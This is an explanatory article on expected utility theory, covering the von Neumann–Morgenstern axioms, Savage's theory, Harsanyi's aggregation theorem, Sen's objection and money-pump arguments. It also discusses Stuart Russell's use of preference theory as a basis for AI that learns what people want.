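# Preferences over Uncertain Futures as a Model of Human Values in Economics and AI

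## What it means to prefer one uncertain future to another

Economists and many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) model what a person values as a ranking of possible futures and of gambles in which each future has a stated probability. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if such a ranking meets a few conditions, each future can be assigned a number so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average number. Economists call these numbers utilities. Health economists use them to compare treatments, and AI developers use related formulas to train systems on human choices. Critics doubt that utilities can capture what it is like to live through a future, which is a large part of why people care which future they get.

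### A choice between two jobs

A nurse has a permanent post in the town where she grew up, and a hospital abroad offers her a job. The move may turn out very well (work she likes, a city she comes to love) or badly (a hostile ward, loneliness, a return home after a year with no job). Staying, going with success and going with failure are three *outcomes*. An outcome is one complete way things could turn out, in all the respects she cares about. If she cares how her father copes without her, she would have to split "the move goes well" into futures in which he copes and futures in which he doesn't. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that three outcomes are enough.

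Going abroad is a *lottery*, meaning a list of outcomes with probabilities that add up to one. Suppose the move has a 60 percent chance of going well and a 40 percent chance of going badly. Staying is also a lottery, with a single outcome at probability one. Her *preference relation* is her ranking of outcomes and lotteries, pair by pair. Given any two, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. This assumes that she can always give an answer, which is contested.

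A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that a preferred outcome gets a higher number. The nurse ranks the good move first, staying second and the bad move last. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that order, and so do 3, 2.9 and 1. Numbers that represent only an order are called *ordinal* utilities. They aren't enough to determine whether she should go, because two scales with the same order can lead to opposite choices. With a 60% chance that the move turns out well, its average utility is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 on both scales. That is higher than the utility of staying on the first scale, which is 2, but lower than on the second, which is 2.9.

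We still need to know how far staying lies above the bad move, compared with how far the good move lies above staying. The philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, proposed to measure this with lotteries, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains with an example about holidays. For the nurse, we vary the chance that the move goes well until she no longer minds whether she goes or stays. Suppose she reaches that point at 75 percent. If we give the bad move a utility of 0 and the good move a utility of 1, staying must have a utility of 0.75, because she finds it exactly as desirable as a lottery worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0. The real move has a 60 percent chance of going well, so its *expected utility* is only 0.6, and she stays.

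In general, a lottery that gives outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ has the expected utility

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The utilities in this formula must be *cardinal*, meaning that the relative sizes of the differences between them matter. For the nurse, the gap between the bad move and staying is three times the gap between staying and the good move. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. If we gave the bad move 1 and the good move 5, staying would get 4 and the real move 3.4. Staying would still rank above the real move, and the ratio of the gaps would still be three to one. But it is meaningless to say that staying is worth three quarters as much as a good move, because on the new scale the fraction is four fifths.

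### From money to preferences

The first people to study gambles mathematically valued them in money. Russell (2022) recounts in *If We Succeed* that the theologian Antoine Arnauld proposed in the seventeenth century that people should maximise the expected value of the outcome. By that rule, a 5 percent chance of $100, worth $5 on average, beats a 20 percent chance of $10, worth $2. The rule works poorly for large prizes. In 1713 Nicholas Bernoulli described a game in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives 2ⁿ ducats if that happens on toss n. Each possible length of the game adds one ducat to the average payout, so the average is infinite. But real people would not value the game so highly, according to the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economic thought.

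His cousin Daniel Bernoulli (1954), in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, the English version of a Latin paper of 1738, argued that the value of a thing depends on "the utility it yields" and not on its price. In his example, a very poor man holds a ticket with an even chance of twenty thousand ducats or nothing. The man would be sensible to sell it for nine thousand, a thousand less than its average payoff, and a rich man would be sensible to buy it at that price. Bernoulli supposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what the person already owns, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. Suppose two players own a hundred ducats each and stake fifty on a fair toss. For each player, facing the toss is equivalent to owning √(50 × 150) ducats for certain, or just under 87, so agreeing to play is as bad as losing more than thirteen ducats. The effect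 is large for modern fortunes too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible*, reports asking his graduate students what chance of a billion dollars would make them give up a guaranteed ten million, and they answered around 50 percent.

Bernoulli treated utility as an inner quantity that explained why people bet as they do. In the 1930s and 1940s, as Quiggin (2002) describes in *Expected utility*, economists rebuilt their subject on preferences and tried to do without utility altogether. They meant to keep only an order of preference, but *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that without numerical utilities, a rational person has nothing to average. Von Neumann and Morgenstern recovered the numbers in 1944 by laying down axioms for preferences between lotteries and deriving utilities from those axioms. The second edition of their book, in 1947, contained the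 proof. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* calls their hypothesis formally identical to Bernoulli's, with a somewhat different interpretation. Their theory starts from preferences and uses utility to represent them, whereas Bernoulli used utility to explain preferences.

### Values as preferences

Russell bases a proposal for safe AI on this theory. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, and that the machine should start out uncertain what they are. People often ask whose values he means to install. In his answer, which Gardels reprints in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell explains that he uses "value" as a technical term from economics and AI. It is close to utility and measures "the degree of desirability of anything from pizza to paradise", whereas in ordinary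 speech values are what people use to resolve moral dilemmas. He wants machines to "learn to predict better, for each person, which life that person would prefer", and to treat their predictions as uncertain and incomplete.

*If We Succeed* describes these preferences as "our preferences among lotteries over complete futures". A small request expresses only part of them. Russell remarks in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that someone who asks for coffee would on the whole rather have coffee than not, but does not want anyone to empty her bank account or cross a desert to get it. A machine that took the request as its whole objective would not account for her other preferences.

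People may not have a ranking of complete futures, and Russell concedes that they do not act as if they had one. He blames the complexity of their decisions, not the preferences themselves, since people cannot even find the right moves in chess, which has clear rules and a short horizon. His claim is about what a person could say under ideal conditions. If she could watch two films, each showing a future life she might lead in enough detail to amount to a virtual experience, she could say which life she prefers, or that she is indifferent. He thinks avoiding disaster requires even less, because adults need only recognise a catastrophic future when someone spells it out for them.

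Comparing two films gives only an order, though. To learn whether the nurse should accept a 60 percent chance of one film and a 40 percent chance of another, someone would have to ask her about lotteries over films, and her answers would have to satisfy the axioms. Russell's picture makes it plausible that outcomes can be ranked, but the theorem is needed to get cardinal numbers.

In his *Nobel Lecture*, the economist Gary Becker (1993) assumes that "individuals maximize welfare as they conceive it", whether they are selfish, altruistic or spiteful, and that they try their best to anticipate the uncertain consequences of their actions. He gives the example of driving to an examination when he was late and having to decide where to park. He weighed the chance and size of a parking fine against the price of a car park, left the car on the street, and began to think about crime as the same kind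 of decision.

Becker calls his approach a method of analysis and uses it mainly to explain what happens to groups and markets. If the assumption is wrong about one driver, an economist makes a poor prediction about that driver. Russell needs more from the assumption. His machines would act on a person's ranking for her benefit, so the ranking has to exist, a machine has to be able to discover it, and satisfying it has to be good for her or at least be what she is entitled to. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) raises a concern about the second requirement, because the approach depends on knowing what people truly prefer, which people have long been trying to work out.

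### Three things "utility" can mean

Suppose the nurse stays because she promised her father that she would. Her choice ranks staying above moving, but she may still long for the city abroad. Which life would be better for her is a separate question. Writers use the word "utility" for what she chooses, what she longs for, and what would be better for her, often without saying which they mean.

When "preference" is used to summarise a person's choices, it doesn't refer to anything in their head. Russell calls maximising expected utility "a purely external description of a rational entity". A cyclist without brakes who would rather hit a wall at ten miles an hour than at twenty fits this description, even though he calculates nothing. Economists who work with "revealed preference" go further and treat a preference as simply a disposition to choose.

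According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most philosophers and decision theorists think instead that a preference is a judgement about which option is more desirable, and that this judgement explains the choice. Even on this view, the nurse's 0.75 does not by itself measure how strongly she wants to stay, because it came from a question about risk. Someone who hated uncertainty might give the same answer while thinking the good move far better than staying. *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern* accordingly limits the cardinal reading to lotteries.

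Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, hoped in the eighteenth century to calculate something closer to how good a life is for the person living it. This can differ from the utility the person gives that life. Russell insists that a rational person may want a life of self-denial, spent on reducing the suffering of others, and so give a high utility to a life that may be wretched to live. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that two people can have identical preferences over every option and every lottery, and so be represented by the same utility function, even though the top option may be a dream come true for one and the least bad option for the other.

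AI researchers often write the utility of a future as a sum of rewards for the events in it, which looks like Bentham's method. Russell points out that the sum depends on an extra assumption that if two futures begin with the same event, a person's preference between them stays the same after that event has happened. He adds that rationality does not require this assumption, and that it excludes anyone whose preferences change over time. Psychologists distinguish two of the meanings of "utility". *Decision utility* is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, and *experienced utility* is how good or bad the outcome feels while it lasts.

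### Goods that have to be lived through

The distinction between choosing and feeling matters most for *experiential goods*, which people value for what it is like to live through them. One example is hearing a string quartet play. A listener who sleeps through the performance misses what she came for, even though she attended. The formal model allows for such goods. An outcome includes everything about how things turn out that matters to the person, so it can include how the music sounds to her.

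It is unclear whether the nurse can rank a future she has not experienced. A regular concertgoer can compare an evening of Haydn with an evening at home, but it is less clear what someone who has never heard music would be comparing. Russell's films do not help much here, because he stipulates that each one is a virtual experience, so the viewer knows what both lives are like before she ranks them. The nurse has to decide without that knowledge. Five years abroad may also change what she wants. Russell calls this the plasticity of preferences, and in *If We Succeed* he asks, without answering, whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average over time.

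A person's choices may not track how an experience feels, even if she has had it before, because she decides whether to repeat it from memory, and her memory may be a poor record of the experience. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell lists "memory-laden preferences" among the difficulties for his own proposal, alongside the "two selves" of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, one of which lives through an experience while the other remembers it and makes the decisions. If the two selves disagree about the concert, a machine that perfectly predicted the listener's choices would be serving the self that remembers it.

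## The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and what its numbers mean

Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from four conditions, or *axioms*, on how a person ranks lotteries. The meaning of these numbers depends on how the proof constructs them.

### The four axioms

Let L, M and N be lotteries, where a future that is certain counts as a lottery with one outcome. L ≽ M means the person likes L at least as much as M, and L ∼ M means she is indifferent between them. The lottery pL + (1 − p)M yields L with probability p and M otherwise.

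*Completeness* requires that for any L and M, L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. The nurse may prefer staying, prefer going or be indifferent, but she must be able to compare the two. This is a mild requirement when the options are similar, as two investment portfolios are. It is harder to meet in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where two more people learn to read in one option and two more people live to sixty in the other.

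*Transitivity* requires that if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. Someone who likes Lisbon at least as much as Lyon, and Lyon at least as much as Leeds, must like Lisbon at least as much as Leeds. A car buyer may break this rule if he compares the first car with the second by speed, the second with the third by safety, and the first with the third by looks. He could then prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

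*Continuity* requires that if L ≽ M ≽ N, there is some probability p at which M ∼ pL + (1 − p)N. That is, some mixture of the better and the worse lottery is exactly as good as the one in between. So no outcome is so bad that a person would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its chance. Many people would say they would accept no risk of death for ten dollars, but they would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped, despite a very small chance of being killed by a car.

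*Independence* requires that L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for every N and every p above zero. Suppose the nurse prefers staying to going, then learns of a one-in-five chance that her father will fall ill, in which case she will move in with him whatever she has decided. That chance is the same whether she plans to stay or go, so the axiom requires her still to prefer staying. The rule would be unreasonable for goods that people consume together. For example, someone who prefers white wine to red may prefer red with steak. In a lottery, though, she gets either the wine or the steak, never both, so the steak cannot affect how much she enjoys the wine.

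The proof also assumes that people judge a lottery whose prizes are lotteries by its overall odds. They must treat a half chance of getting a ticket that has a half chance of winning as a quarter chance of winning. A gambler who enjoys the suspense of two draws violates this assumption, and von Neumann and Morgenstern recognised that their theory could not account for a taste for gambling itself.

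They proved that a ranking meets all these conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that L ≽ M exactly when the expected utility of L is at least that of M. Economists call the values of u *vNM utilities*. Because the result holds in both directions, a single clear violation of an axiom shows that no such function fits the person's preferences exactly. Whether rationality requires people to obey the axioms is a separate dispute.

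### How the proof builds the utilities

The proof turns every lottery into a gamble between the best future and the worst one, because such gambles are easy to compare. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates the steps with pieces of fruit, but the job offer works just as well.

Suppose a colleague of the nurse receives the same offer. He also ranks a good move first, staying second and a bad move last. We give the good move a utility of 1 and the bad move a utility of 0. As with the nurse, we then look for the chance of a good move that would make him indifferent between moving and staying. Such a chance exists by the continuity axiom, and there is only one because the axioms imply that he prefers a higher chance of the good move to a lower one. He answers 70 percent, so we define the utility of staying as 0.7.

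The hospital now tells him that there is a 50 percent chance the move will go well, a 20 percent chance it will go badly, and a 30 percent chance the hospital will run out of money before he leaves, in which case he will stay. We cannot yet compare this offer with staying for certain, because it contains all three futures. But he is indifferent between staying and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of a good move, so by independence we can replace "staying" in the offer with that gamble.

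| | Good move | Staying | Bad move |
|---|---|---|---|
| The offer | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| The offer after the replacement | 50% + 0.7 × 30% = 71% | none | 20% + 0.3 × 30% = 29% |

The offer is as good to him as a 71 percent chance of a good move, and staying for certain is as good as a 70 percent chance, so he accepts. The expected utility formula gives the same figure: 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.71.

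The figures agree because they come from the same calculation. If we replace each outcome in a lottery with an equally good gamble between the best and worst futures, the total chance of the best future is the lottery's expected utility. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk stress, the averaging comes only from swapping equivalent lotteries and multiplying out the chances. The colleague doesn't need to calculate anything himself.

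Independence permits the swap. Without it, he might be indifferent between staying and the 70 percent gamble when each is offered alone, but still care which of them the larger offer contains. Then we could not tell from the figure of 0.71 whether he would accept the larger offer.

Utilities can also be above 1 or below 0. Suppose a future in which the colleague's partner also finds work abroad is even better than the good move. If the colleague is indifferent between a good move for certain and an 80 percent chance of this future with a 20 percent chance of a bad move, its utility is 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. Now suppose a future in which the colleague is injured abroad is worse than the bad move. If he is indifferent between a bad move for certain and a 20 percent chance of a good move with an 80 percent chance of the injury, the injury has a utility of −0.25, because 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.25) = 0.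 The negative number means only that the injury is worse than the future we happened to put at zero, not that a life with the injury is not worth living.

### One person's scale and another's

As on the nurse's scale, the zero and the unit are arbitrary. If u represents a person's preferences, so does au + b for any positive number a and any number b, and no other utility function gives the right averages. Preserving the order of the outcomes is not enough. Taking the square root of each of the colleague's utilities, for example, raises staying from 0.7 to about 0.84 and keeps the three futures in the same order. But the average for the hospital's offer is now 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.84, or about 0.75, which is less than 0.84, so the new numbers wrongly imply that he would turn the offer down.

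We cannot compare one person's utilities with another's, because each person's zero and unit are arbitrary. The nurse's utility for staying is 0.75 and her colleague's is 0.7, but this doesn't show that staying is better for her than for him. Suppose the hospital has only one post, and we know that the move would go well for whichever of them gets it. If the nurse goes and her colleague stays, their utilities add up to 1 + 0.7 = 1.7. If he goes and she stays, the total is 1 + 0.75 = 1.75, so the higher total comes from giving him the post. But we could equally well measure the nurse's utilities on a scale from 0 to 2, which doubles her numbers. The totals are then 2 + 0.7 = 2.7 if she goes and 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 if he does, so the higher total now comes from giving her the post.

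Neither person's preferences give us a reason to choose one pair of scales over the other. Scoring everyone's best future 1 and worst future 0 would fix the scales, but only by assuming that the difference between best and worst matters equally for everyone. Their choices between lotteries give no evidence for that assumption.

### What an outcome can contain

The proof used the colleague's ranking of his futures but no facts about what those futures contain. An outcome can therefore be a whole life, or a whole history of the world that includes what each moment feels like to the person living through it. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the philosopher Greaves takes outcomes to be "specific enough to pin down everything that matters" to anyone's well-being.

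How we describe outcomes can change a decision. We assumed that if the hospital ran out of money, the colleague would be back where he started. But he might spend months brooding on the job he nearly had. In that case, staying after a cancelled offer is a different outcome from staying by choice, and he may give it a utility of only 0.6. The offer is then worth 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.68, less than the 0.7 of staying by choice, so he declines. The axioms are the same as before, but his disappointment is now counted as part of an outcome.

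The theorem can therefore cover experiential goods, provided that the person can already rank them. The colleague must know how bad his disappointment would be before he can say how much risk he would take to avoid it, and the theorem doesn't explain how he could know. But if economists may add a new feeling to an outcome whenever a choice seems to violate the axioms, no choice could ever count as evidence against them.

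### When nobody supplies the probabilities

The hospital gave the colleague percentages. La Mura (2008) notes in *Projective Expected Utility* that the theorem suits dice and roulette wheels, whose frequencies everyone knows. No such frequencies exist for whether a particular nurse will find a particular ward friendly, so she has to use her own judgement. A theory of her choices therefore has to derive her probabilities as well as her utilities.

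The statistician Leonard Savage showed how to do this in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He replaced lotteries with *acts*. An act assigns an outcome to each *state of the world*, or way that things beyond the person's control might turn out. For example, going for a stroll without an umbrella leads to a miserable wet stroll if it rains and a very comfortable one if it doesn't. If she takes the umbrella, the stroll is comfortable in both states. She ranks the acts, which are described without probabilities.

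We can infer the nurse's beliefs from how she would bet. Suppose she can choose between winning a prize if the ward turns out to be friendly and winning the same prize if a coin lands heads. If she would rather bet on the ward, she considers a friendly ward more likely than heads. This inference requires that changing the prize doesn't change which event she would rather bet on, and that her ranking of outcomes doesn't depend on the state in which they occur. Savage adopted both requirements as axioms.

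His *sure-thing principle* does the work of independence. If two acts have the same outcome in some of the states, that shared outcome must not affect which act she prefers. A further axiom ensures that she can divide the states finely enough to turn comparisons such as "more likely than heads" into exact probabilities. Savage proved that a person who satisfies his axioms ranks an act f by

P(s₁)u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂)u(f(s₂)) + … ,

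where P(s) is her probability for state s and f(s) is the outcome of the act in that state. Her preferences determine P completely, and they determine u except for its zero and unit.

Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a shorter proof in 1963 by combining the two kinds of uncertainty. They compared states of the world to a horse race, whose chances people must judge for themselves, and let the outcome in each state be a spin of a roulette wheel with known chances. The wheel can then be used to measure a person's probabilities. If the nurse is indifferent between a prize she wins when the ward is friendly and a 60 percent chance of the same prize on the wheel, her probability for a friendly ward is 0.6. As La Mura sets out, they needed little more than von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms applied to these combined gambles. They added the conditions that the person is not indifferent between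 everything and that her ranking of roulette lotteries is the same in every state.

This last condition is essential because only the products of probability and utility affect a choice. If we double the utility of everything that happens when the ward is friendly, halve the probability that it is friendly, and rescale the probabilities to add up to one, the nurse's ranking of acts stays the same. Without the condition, we could not tell from her choices whether she thinks a friendly ward is likely or cares more about what happens if it is friendly.

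Savage's theory also requires a person to rank every possible act, where an act is any assignment of outcomes to states. One such act gives her a miserable wet stroll whether it rains or not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody could choose such an act even in principle. Including feelings in the outcomes makes this problem worse. If one outcome is the nurse's relief at finding the ward friendly, she must also rank an act that gives her this relief when the ward is hostile.

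Even if someone satisfies all the axioms, the probabilities and utilities in the expected-utility formula may not be her actual beliefs and desires. A different formula might fit the same preferences and match her thinking better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* acknowledge this, but suggest that her having those beliefs and desires best explains why the formula fits.

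### Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities

Utilitarians hold that one outcome is better than another if it contains a greater sum of well-being. Bentham told his readers to add up the good and bad effects of an act on each person, but Greaves finds no attempt in Bentham's work to justify adding. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi tried to justify it with his *aggregation theorem*.

Harsanyi assumed that each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the expected utility axioms, and that the overall ranking, which a moral observer would use, satisfies them too. He connected the individual rankings to the overall one by a principle of unanimity. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. He concluded that the overall ranking must have the form that Mongin (1994) writes as

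u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b,

where u₁ to uₙ are the individuals' vNM utilities and the a's are weights, which this version of the unanimity principle makes positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the theorem with two people, Ann and Bob, who both like bananas most and coconuts least. On each person's scale, a banana gets 1 and a coconut 0. Suppose Ann's utility for an apple is 0.6 and Bob's for a strawberry is 0.5. On the overall scale, the value is 1 if both have bananas and 0 if both have coconuts. Suppose it is 0.5 if either one has a banana and the other has a coconut.

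Suppose first that Ann has an apple and Bob has a coconut. Ann is indifferent between the apple and a gamble that gives her a banana with 60 percent probability and a coconut otherwise. Bob has a coconut in either case, so by unanimity the apple and the gamble are equally good overall, and the overall value is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. By the same reasoning, the overall value if Ann has a coconut and Bob has a strawberry is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

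To find the value of Ann having an apple and Bob a strawberry, we compare two coin flips. In the first, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives both a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Either way, Ann has a half chance of an apple and Bob a half chance of a strawberry, so the two flips are equally good for each of them and therefore equally good overall. The first is worth half the value we want, and the second is worth half of 0.30 plus half of 0.25, so the value we want is 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55, a weighted sum of Ann's utility and Bob's.

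Someone who values equality can object to the comparison of the two coin tosses. With the first toss, either both people get something they like or neither does, whereas the second always leaves one with a coconut while the other does better. Greaves grants that anyone who thinks equality of well-being is valuable in itself has a principled reason to reject unanimity about lotteries.

The theorem also doesn't determine how much weight each person's utility gets. In the example, we assumed that a banana for Ann counts as much overall as a banana for Bob. Weymark's 1991 chapter *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* describes Harsanyi's results as supporting "weighted utilitarian" rules, and Greaves agrees that the theorem establishes no more than that. The same problem arises for an AI system that has to serve many people. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a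 proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more. The LessWrong forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* uses the theorem to argue that an AI serving many people should add up their utilities after putting them on a common scale, but someone still has to choose that scale.

### Risk and well-being in one curve

Harsanyi's theorem is about sums of vNM utilities, while utilitarians want to add up well-being. The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that the two may be different quantities, and Weymark later formalized the objection.

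Suppose Ann's vNM utility for a yearly income of x thousand pounds is √x. An income of 25 thousand has a utility of 5. An even chance of 100 thousand or nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0, which is also 5. She is therefore indifferent between 25 thousand for certain and a gamble that pays 50 thousand on average. Her utility curve is *concave*, meaning it gets flatter as income rises. This makes her *risk averse*, which means she prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average.

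There are at least two explanations. Perhaps the first 25 thousand improves Ann's life as much as the next 75 thousand do, and she is willing to gamble with her well-being at fair odds. Or perhaps every thousand pounds improves her life by the same amount, but she dislikes risking a bad life for the chance of a very good one. If w(x) is her well-being at income x, her utility is

u(x) = g(w(x)),

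where g reflects her attitude to risks to her own well-being. On the first explanation w(x) = √x and g changes nothing. On the second w(x) = x and g takes the square root. Many combinations in between would also produce √x. Ann's choices between lotteries reveal u, but they do not show how much of its curvature comes from w and how much from g.

The difference matters when we add up utilities across people. Suppose everyone is like Ann and has equal weight, and the second explanation is correct, so that well-being equals income in thousands. In one society, one person has 100 thousand and another has nothing. In a second society, both have 49 thousand. Total well-being is 100 in the first and 98 in the second, so a utilitarian prefers the first. But the vNM utilities add up to 10 in the first and 7 + 7 = 14 in the second, so Harsanyi's formula ranks the second higher. On these assumptions,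 his formula expresses *prioritarianism* rather than utilitarianism. Prioritarianism is the view that a gain in well-being matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off.

We can change the numbers and the averaging rule together without changing which choices they imply. This answers a reply that Harsanyi's defenders might make, that vNM utility must be the right measure because only vNM utilities give the right averages for lotteries. For the nurse's colleague, we can use the square-root figures again, with staying at 0.84, and value a lottery by squaring each outcome's number, averaging the squares and taking the square root of the result. Staying is then worth √0.70 and the hospital's offer √0.71, so he still accepts the offer, and all his other choices stay the same. The vNM numbers are the ones that work with simple averaging, but we need a further argument to show that simple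 averaging also reveals how much better one life is than another.

### Harsanyi's side of the dispute

Harsanyi replied that Sen was engaged in an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". If Sen accepts the axioms and the principle of unanimity, he must rank policies by a weighted sum of vNM utilities. He would then use those utilities to represent people's interests in every decision while refusing to call them welfare. This is a good answer on policy. Anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises and the equal weights must choose equal incomes in the example of the two societies, whatever the relation between income and well-being. But the answer does not show that the sum is a sum of well-being, and Greaves thinks Harsanyi never grasped this point.

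She defends him anyway, on the ground that "well-being" may never have referred to a precise quantity. She imagines people who store cubic packages of different sizes and ask whether a package twice as big as another needs a doorway twice as wide. The question has no definite answer, because "twice as big" might refer to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume, and people never settled which they meant. In the same way, earlier utilitarians may have agreed about which lives were better without having fixed what it means for one difference in well-being to be twice another. If so, Harsanyi was entitled to use vNM utility to make "well-being" precise, much as physicists had to decide what "mass" would mean after Einstein.

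Von Neumann and Morgenstern had suggested something similar, observing that people could at first say only that one thing was warmer than another, until thermometry gave the size of the difference a meaning too. The philosopher John Broome also doubts that people have a clear intuitive idea of how much better one thing is than another.

Sen thinks people do have such an idea. In a dialogue he wrote, the character who speaks for him explains that his welfare numbers reflect introspection. Greaves objects that people can feel able to introspect on a quantity even if no definite quantity exists. She also rejects the view that a concept is meaningless without a procedure for measuring it, since physicists cannot define force or mass separately by such a procedure.

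Other authors have tried to answer Sen's objection while keeping a separate notion of well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) start from a utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes, assume that it can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions, and show that the theorem then yields a weighted version of the original sum. The argument depends heavily on that assumption. The assumption fails for the society of people like Ann if their vNM utility is the square root of their well-being, because the utilitarian ranking then favours the unequal society while Harsanyi's equally weighted formula favours the equal one. Weymark (2005) reconsiders the objection in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* and concedes that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, though he finds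 their defence of Harsanyi inadequate on normative grounds.

Greaves's defence is most convincing if there is no other way to measure differences in well-being. In her own example, though, each package has both a side length and a volume, and someone hiring a van needs to know the volume. Once we distinguish the two quantities, the question of which one matters for the job is no longer about terminology. Similarly, if psychologists can measure how good a life feels to the person living it without asking her about gambles, they have a second quantity besides vNM utility, and choosing between them requires an argument.

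## Whether a rational person must satisfy the axioms

A person who breaks one of the axioms has no vNM utility function, but that doesn't show that she has made a mistake. Philosophers who think she has made one usually argue that she would accept each trade in a series that leaves her with what she had at the start, but less money. They call such a series a *money pump*.

### Paying to go round in a circle

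In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) adapts an example from 1955 in which a man can have one of three university posts. He prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to a full professorship at $5,000 because it pays much more. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship because it is more prestigious and pays only slightly less. For the same reason, he prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship. These preferences form a cycle, which transitivity forbids. The man starts with a contract as a full professor, and the dean charges him $20 each time he exchanges his contract for another.

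| Trade | He gives up | He receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full professor, $5,000 | Assistant professor, $6,000 | $20 |
| 2 | Assistant professor, $6,000 | Associate professor, $5,500 | $40 |
| 3 | Associate professor, $5,500 | Full professor, $5,000 | $60 |

He now has his first contract back and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again.

The man can avoid exploitation if he looks ahead. If he knows that these three offers are coming, he can predict that he would accept the third. Accepting the second would therefore leave him a full professor with less money, which he likes less than staying an assistant professor. So he accepts the first offer and refuses the second, having paid $20 for a post he prefers to his original one.

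Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, describe a sequence of offers that extracts money even from someone who looks ahead. The dean first asks for $20 to go away and leave the man a full professor. If the man refuses, the dean will offer to make him an associate professor for free, and if he refuses that, an assistant professor for free. If he refuses all three, he stays a full professor and pays nothing. Accepting any offer ends the meeting.

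The man reasons backwards. He would accept the last offer, so refusing the second would make him an assistant professor. He would rather be an associate professor, so he would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer would therefore make him an associate professor. He would rather pay $20 to stay a full professor, so he accepts the first offer and pays for a post he could have kept for free.

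This argument assumes that at each offer he considers only the options still open to him, a principle Gustafsson calls *decision-tree separability*. A more resolute man would decide at the start to refuse every offer, and stick to his plan. Gustafsson replies that when the last offer comes, the man still prefers to be an assistant professor, and having made a plan gives him no reason to refuse. If he changes his preferences and no longer wants the post, he has escaped by giving up his cyclic preferences, which is what the argument recommends. For the same reason, Gustafsson isn't worried by evidence that real people don't let anyone pump them for long.

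Transitivity also forbids some patterns that are not cycles, and Mongin (*The Extended Money Pump Argument*, 2012) points out that the classic pump does not cover them. Suppose a coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and is indifferent in both cases, but she can tell one lump from three and prefers three. Gustafsson turns such patterns into cycles by adding small costs. If she would pay up to ten cents to have three lumps instead of one, her preferences form a cycle in which she prefers three lumps for six cents to one free lump, one free lump to two lumps for three cents, and two lumps for three cents to three lumps for six cents.

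This argument assumes that if she ranks two things equally, adding even a tiny cost to one makes her prefer the other. Gustafsson admits that this assumption may seem to take part of the conclusion for granted, and he gives a second version that uses gambles instead. Both versions also assume completeness.

### Two careers and a small raise

The completeness axiom requires that, given any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose a student has thought hard about whether to become a doctor or a cellist and doesn't prefer either. If she were indifferent, any improvement to one career would make her prefer it. Now suppose the doctor's salary rises by £500 a year. She would rather be a doctor with the raise than without it, but she still doesn't prefer being a doctor to being a cellist. She then violates completeness because she has a *preferential gap*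 between the careers, meaning that she neither prefers one nor ranks them equally.

Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them, so the student could satisfy completeness without having compared every pair in advance. Gustafsson likens this to a calculator, which can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. The student violates completeness because she has compared the careers and still has no ranking.

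The test depends on transitivity, because someone could insist that the student is indifferent between being a cellist and being a doctor at either salary. Her ranking would then be complete but intransitive, like the coffee drinker's. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out the exact conditions under which tests like this reveal a gap. They conclude that the tests need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and arguably reveal one only if the person's ranking is complete. The student's answers illustrate this, since they violate transitivity only if we insist that her ranking is complete.

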